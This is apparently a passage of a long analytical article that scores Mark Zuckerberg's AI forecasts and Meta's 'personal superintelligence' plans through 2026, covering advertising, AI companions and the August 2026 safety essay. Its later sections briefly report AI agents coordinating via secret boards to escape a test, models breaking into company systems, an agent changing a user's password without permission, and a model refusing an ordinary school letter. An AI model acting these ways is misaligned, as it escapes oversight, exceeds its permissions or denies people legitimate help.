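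The licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets "many developers" use the model for free, so some will have to pay or ask permission. Meta also kept its best model closed. It had introduced Muse Wonder three days earlier, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, the model is available through the API and Muse Code, a programming tool, with the fuller version for subscribers only. Meta gave away the best model it had finished in the Llama years, but it now sells its best model and gives away a weaker one, so developers who want the newest Meta model depend on Meta much as they would on OpenAI.

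### Four ways to make money

In 2025 Zuckerberg told Thompson how AI would pay for itself, starting with the opportunity closest to Meta's existing business.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Position by October 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes, targets and measures adverts | 9 million small businesses use at least one AI tool to make adverts | Partly met |
| AI fills feeds with new content | AI clearly improves recommendations; little evidence on AI-made posts | Partly met |
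| Every business has an AI agent for sales and support "within a few years" | More than 1 million businesses use Meta's each week | Not yet due |
| Meta AI grows from about a billion monthly users and earns money | Daily use is up 60% since a rebuild; subscriptions have begun | Partly met |

For advertising, he imagined a business that connects its bank account, states the result it wants and leaves everything else to Meta. He said Meta was "pretty close" to making the adverts itself. The targeting was already largely automatic, since Meta had spent years discouraging advertisers from choosing their own audience. By July 2026, advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $75 billion a year through Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools. That is about a third of Meta's advertising revenue at the second quarter's pace. But a business can use an AI tool to make extra versions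 of a picture without handing Meta the whole job, and Meta doesn't publish how many businesses have handed over all of it.

He also said he "wouldn't be surprised" if advertising grew "by a very meaningful amount" as a share of the economy. Meta's growth isn't enough to tell whether he was right, because some of it comes from money that companies were already spending on ads elsewhere.

Zuckerberg forecast that AI would get better at choosing what to show people in their feeds and would make a growing share of what they saw. The first prediction is holding up. Time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and finance chief Susan Li credited mainly better recommendations. A language model now processes every public post in Instagram's main feed and Reels to identify what it is about. As for the second prediction, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-made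 videos, in September 2025. Ten months later Zuckerberg was still telling investors that there was "going to be" a nearly infinite universe of personalised content. Meta has published no figure for how much AI-made content people watch.

Zuckerberg based his prediction about sales agents on Thailand and Vietnam. He recalled, with some hesitation, that they were about sixth and seventh among Meta's countries by revenue, although their economies rank in the thirties. He thought this was because shops there can afford staff to answer messages all day, and that AI would make such labour cheap everywhere. His argument depends on wages being the main obstacle to selling by chat elsewhere, but Americans are used to buying from websites, and many may not want to chat with a shop.

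A million businesses a week is a fast start for agents that Meta released globally only that spring, but it is about 1% of the more than 100 million small businesses that Zuckerberg said use Meta's platforms. The best example on the July call was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, whose agent handled 85% of its WhatsApp conversations without human help. Daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier, though some of that growth might have happened without the agent. Zuckerberg had said that Meta would charge nothing until an agent brought in extra sales. For now Meta uses a mix of subscriptions and charges by volume, and he says he expects to move towards payment by results.

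Meta AI still had "over 1 billion" monthly users in October 2025, according to the summary *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, so its reach had not obviously grown in six months. Daily use rose 60% after Meta rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark, which is more encouraging, but Meta gave no starting number. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the assistant's weakness in the United States would "probably not" be acceptable for long. Meta released a separate personal agent, also called Muse, in August 2026. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. That is fewer than 3% of the population after about two months, and some account holders have probably stopped using it.

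### What it costs

By Zuckerberg's standard, two or three big successes out of these four are enough. Advertising is already one, and better recommendations are arguably a second, but both belong to the business Meta had before ChatGPT. Its apps' non-advertising revenue, including WhatsApp's paid messages and subscriptions, reached $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, less than 2% of the total.

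It is also unclear how much Meta's older businesses need a model as good as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that "over time, you want to be at the frontier". Li told investors in July 2026 that Meta could serve valuable AI products to its users "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", though she thought frontier models would open new markets. If she is right, the gains in advertising justify spending a lot on computing, but not necessarily the cost of trying to match the leading laboratories.

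That cost has risen quickly. In October 2025 Meta expected capital spending of $70 billion to $72 billion for the year, KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported. A year later it expected $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The 2026 figure is about one and a half times everything Reality Labs has lost since late 2020. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres keep their value for some years and Meta could rent them out. Zuckerberg says other companies have offered well above what Meta paid for its computing capacity. Thompson's invented speech had proposed renting some of it out on short terms, with Meta taking it back only when it could earn more by using it itself.

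Thompson's opinion of the spending changed over the autumn. In August he found Meta's promises about future AI products "disconcerting". By late October, after the releases of Muse and Muse Wonder, he wrote that Zuckerberg was delivering on his promise and argued that investors who believed in Muse had to support the spending.

Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, but its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion. Gerut reports that Meta plans to create a new class of stock and move money out of Reality Labs to keep paying for AI.

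## How did "personal AI" become "personal superintelligence", and what does he say about the risks?

In April 2025 Zuckerberg told Stratechery that he wanted Meta AI to be "your personal AI". It would remember earlier conversations, which he expected every assistant to do, and would also use what Meta had learned about its user from Facebook and Instagram. He wanted it to have "a theory of mind", the psychologists' term for understanding what someone else believes, wants and feels. He said that many people may know someone likes mixed martial arts, but a good friend knows what is really going on in that person's life. Zuckerberg hoped such an assistant would make him a better friend, because he forgets things about people he cares about and leaves plans until the last minute.

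Zuckerberg expected rising productivity in "this AGI future" to continue a hundred-year trend of people working less and spending more time on entertainment and culture, much of it in Meta's feeds. The trend is real, but most of the fall in the US working week came before 1950, even though productivity has risen several-fold since then. He didn't discuss how people would earn a living if AI did their work.

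### Companions

Zuckerberg also cited a finding that the average American has fewer than three friends and would like more. That number is doubtful, because Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 38% of American adults said they had five or more close friends and 8% said they had none, which probably puts the average above three. He thought everyone should have a therapist to talk to and that people without one would have an AI. He said the AI would not replace their friends and would "probably be additive".

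He was wary of experts who might disagree. In 2017 Facebook had shown people less video because research suggested that passive watching was bad for them, and he now thought he had deferred too much to "so-called experts". He said that when an expert calls something bad and its users call it good, the users are right "9 times out of 10", but he gave no evidence for the ratio. Users' judgment may be a fair guide to which videos adults enjoy, but it is a worse guide to AI companions, because some users are children, the harm can be slow, and a lonely person may not notice that a chatbot is flattering them.

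Two days before the interview, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Thompson didn't ask about it. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children.

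Meta began training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents block AI characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters, though not to the main assistant, until a new version was ready. Journalists and officials had forced these changes, so Zuckerberg's rule about users and experts held up poorly here. He could reply that children are an exception his rule allows for. The inquiries were mostly about minors, so it remains an open question whether an AI therapist helps adults who have no human one.

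### The letter of July 2025

Meta reorganised its AI work in June 2025. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and that Zuckerberg put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, at the centre of Meta's AI effort. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs to staff and promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". He recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with some offers reportedly above $100 million. Meta's Llama models had underwhelmed Silicon Valley, according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). The word "superintelligence" probably made Meta sound more ambitious to the people he was trying to hire.

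Meta's public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, followed on 30 July. In it, Zuckerberg writes that Meta's AI systems have begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence is "now in sight". He wants everyone to have their own. He says unnamed rivals would instead use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole". He writes that the rest of the decade "seems likely to be the decisive period" for which of these happens, which is not the same as forecasting that superintelligence will exist by 2030.

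Much of the letter repeats the April interview in grander language. In both, Zuckerberg describes an assistant that knows its user deeply, helps them be a better friend and works best through glasses. The letter adds a claim about self-improvement, for which he gives no measurements, and an argument about who should direct the technology.

He also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", without naming any, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back open releases, and Meta did keep its first Muse model closed. But Zuckerberg had attached a similar condition to his January 2024 promise of open general intelligence.

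### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg did name the risks a year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about ten times as long. He begins by predicting that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He expects everyone to have an agent that works for them around the clock and a patient tutor in every subject, and very small companies to do what large ones do now. He also predicts more employment over time, whereas in 2025 he had looked forward to less work. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so people will do better to use it for inventing things than for automating existing jobs. This assumes that invention is more profitable, but many companies would get a safer return from cutting jobs.

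Zuckerberg thinks it is "fundamentally flawed" to hope that alignment researchers, who try to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, could produce a single benevolent superintelligence if they had enough time. People want incompatible things, he argues, so it would have to favour some people's values over others'. He would rather rely on a balance of power, in which billions of people have their own agents and check one another, as voters, businesses and institutions do now. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

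Zuckerberg is right that no system can satisfy everyone, but an AI might also fail to serve anyone, including its owner, and handing out more copies doesn't fix that. This is Casey Newton's main objection in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, where he argues that Zuckerberg has turned the question of whether people can control AI systems into one about who holds power. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points to OpenAI agents that used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test. A Meta model had also entered a real company's systems during testing, days before the essay came out.

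Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, drew a stronger conclusion from the break-ins. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Aguirre asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter" and called on governments to facilitate a pause on advanced AI. A pause would at least give researchers time to work on control, but without China's cooperation it would have the effect Zuckerberg fears.

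### Lawyers, hackers and viruses

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. The analogy leaves out that equally good lawyers lead to a fair result because a neutral judge decides between them and the police enforce the decision. Superintelligent agents would often compete with nobody to judge between them or enforce a decision.

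Access wouldn't be equal, either. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but those who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Muse's better versions already cost $20 or $100 a month. A rich litigant could therefore pay for more thinking. *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) makes a similar objection about companies. Giving everyone an agent does little to spread ownership of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of it, and Meta is trying to catch up with them.

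He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their systems. But attackers gain more than defenders, at least at first, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find all the serious ones, fix them and get everyone to install the fixes. Defenders do get to search their own code before releasing it, and they often have more computers. If AI eventually makes most code verifiably secure, as Zuckerberg expects, defenders should have the advantage. Until then, a hospital that rarely updates its software gains less from a new model than its attackers do.

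Zuckerberg's own proposals imply that wide release doesn't help defenders straight away. He wants AI companies to give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and to provide engineers to help use them. The government could then get a head start on securing critical systems before the public gets the finished model. But an early checkpoint may lack hacking skills that the model picks up late in training.

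Zuckerberg's best example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used models of this kind to patch vulnerabilities after a break-in. But an OpenAI agent carried out the break-in, so the case is evidence for both sides.

Biology is a harder case for his theory because a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents and recommends humility. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments and change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Newton replies that trial and error won't work for engineered pandemics, because the first one could be catastrophic.

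### Delay and competition

Zuckerberg thinks that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable", and that a policy delaying American releases by one month could let foreign models get ahead. He allows that more time might be safer when American companies are further ahead. Five weeks after the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Zuckerberg refused.

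Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports his argument that each company has good reason to make its models safe, because people won't use agents that act against them and companies are liable for the harm their models cause. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its personal agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. He also supported outside testing and wanted more independent evaluators.

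The end of that delay supports his argument less well. According to 凤凰网's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, the agent had changed a user's password without permission during a test. In August a 14-person startup called Instinct was quickly winning users with a rival agent. Zuckerberg told Wang and another deputy that they could release Muse despite the risks, and Meta formally released it on 8 September. Competition may eventually punish a company for an unsafe product, but here it also pushed Meta to release one sooner.

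### Losing control

The last risk in the essay is that AI itself gains so much power that it stops serving people or endangers them. Zuckerberg again proposes many agents with different goals, preferably from several companies whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous thing a company could do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, even in the name of safety, because no other system could check it.

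Zuckerberg redefines alignment to suit personal superintelligence. He says an agent should share its user's goals rather than its maker's, within legal and safety limits, and complains that a leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardized testing unethical. He argues that nobody will trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising agents, companies "will have solved alignment". This argument puts too much weight on popularity. Users can see whether an agent booked the right flight, but not how it would behave with more power or when nobody was watching.

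Zuckerberg then turns to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each better version makes further improvements. He says a company that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to this will fall behind, but a system that does it well might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity and overpower everyone else. He proposes that Meta and others build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while reserving "the significant majority" for people's own goals.

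His own figure shows how fragile this is. Suppose the self-improving system runs on a fraction *f* of the world's AI computing power and gets *m* times as much intelligence from it as everyone else would. Its share of total intelligence is *fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*). If *m* is 100, a system with 1% of the computing power has just over half the intelligence, and one with 10% has about 92%. People would stay in control only if their own agents received the improvements almost immediately, leaving little time for testing.

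He also writes that a self-improving AI is "by definition" pursuing its own goals, and that this need not be harmful as long as people hold the balance of power. Both claims are questionable, because engineers can direct a system to improve a model for purposes they have chosen, and such a system might upset that balance. He does say that companies should watch these systems closely and "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour, though he presumably didn't consider the summer's break-ins such a sign.

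The most concrete safeguard is a review by Meta's independent directors, who will approve the safety criteria for new models and check whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that he shouldn't be the only decision-maker, but he controls most of Meta's votes, so he can replace the directors.

### How close is superintelligence?

In January Zuckerberg told investors that 2026 would be "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". Meta has delivered a personal agent, but it isn't superintelligent. In October he said that Meta's new Muse Wonder models had reached the frontier. Forlini reports that Meta's own benchmarks put them ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in coding and memory, and that the testing company Vals ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. These results indicate a very strong model, but they cover far less than most mental work.

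Wang, Meta's AI chief, went further on 22 November, when he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He was responding to a mathematician at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals, who had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. That proof was the strongest evidence Wang offered for his claims.

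Wang also sounds more worried than Zuckerberg. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. He then defended his employer, citing Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their computing power to serve people. Wang still thinks people can choose a different path, and that the next year will matter a great deal.

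| Claim | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone without a therapist will have an AI one | Apr 2025 | None | Many people confide in chatbots; the benefit is unproven | Too vague to score |
| An "AGI future" of less work and more entertainment | Apr 2025 | None | He now predicts more employment | Too vague to score |
| The decade's remaining years will be decisive | Jul 2025 | 2030 | Almost any outcome would fit | Too vague to score |
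| People can use superintelligence | Aug 2026 | "Next few years" | Wang says it is arriving | Not yet due |
| AI brings more employment "over time" | Aug 2026 | None | A bad decade could still count as a transition | Too vague to score |
| Widely available AI makes computer systems more secure | Aug 2026 | "Over time" | AI has helped both attackers and defenders | Too vague to score |

Zuckerberg's safety argument depends on billions of competing agents restraining one another, which has not really been tested. Millions of people have set up Muse accounts, but their agents all come from one company. If that company's models share a flaw, most of the agents will probably have it too, and they would be poor at catching it in one another. Agents from rival companies would make a better test, if they interacted often enough for one to notice and stop another's misbehaviour.
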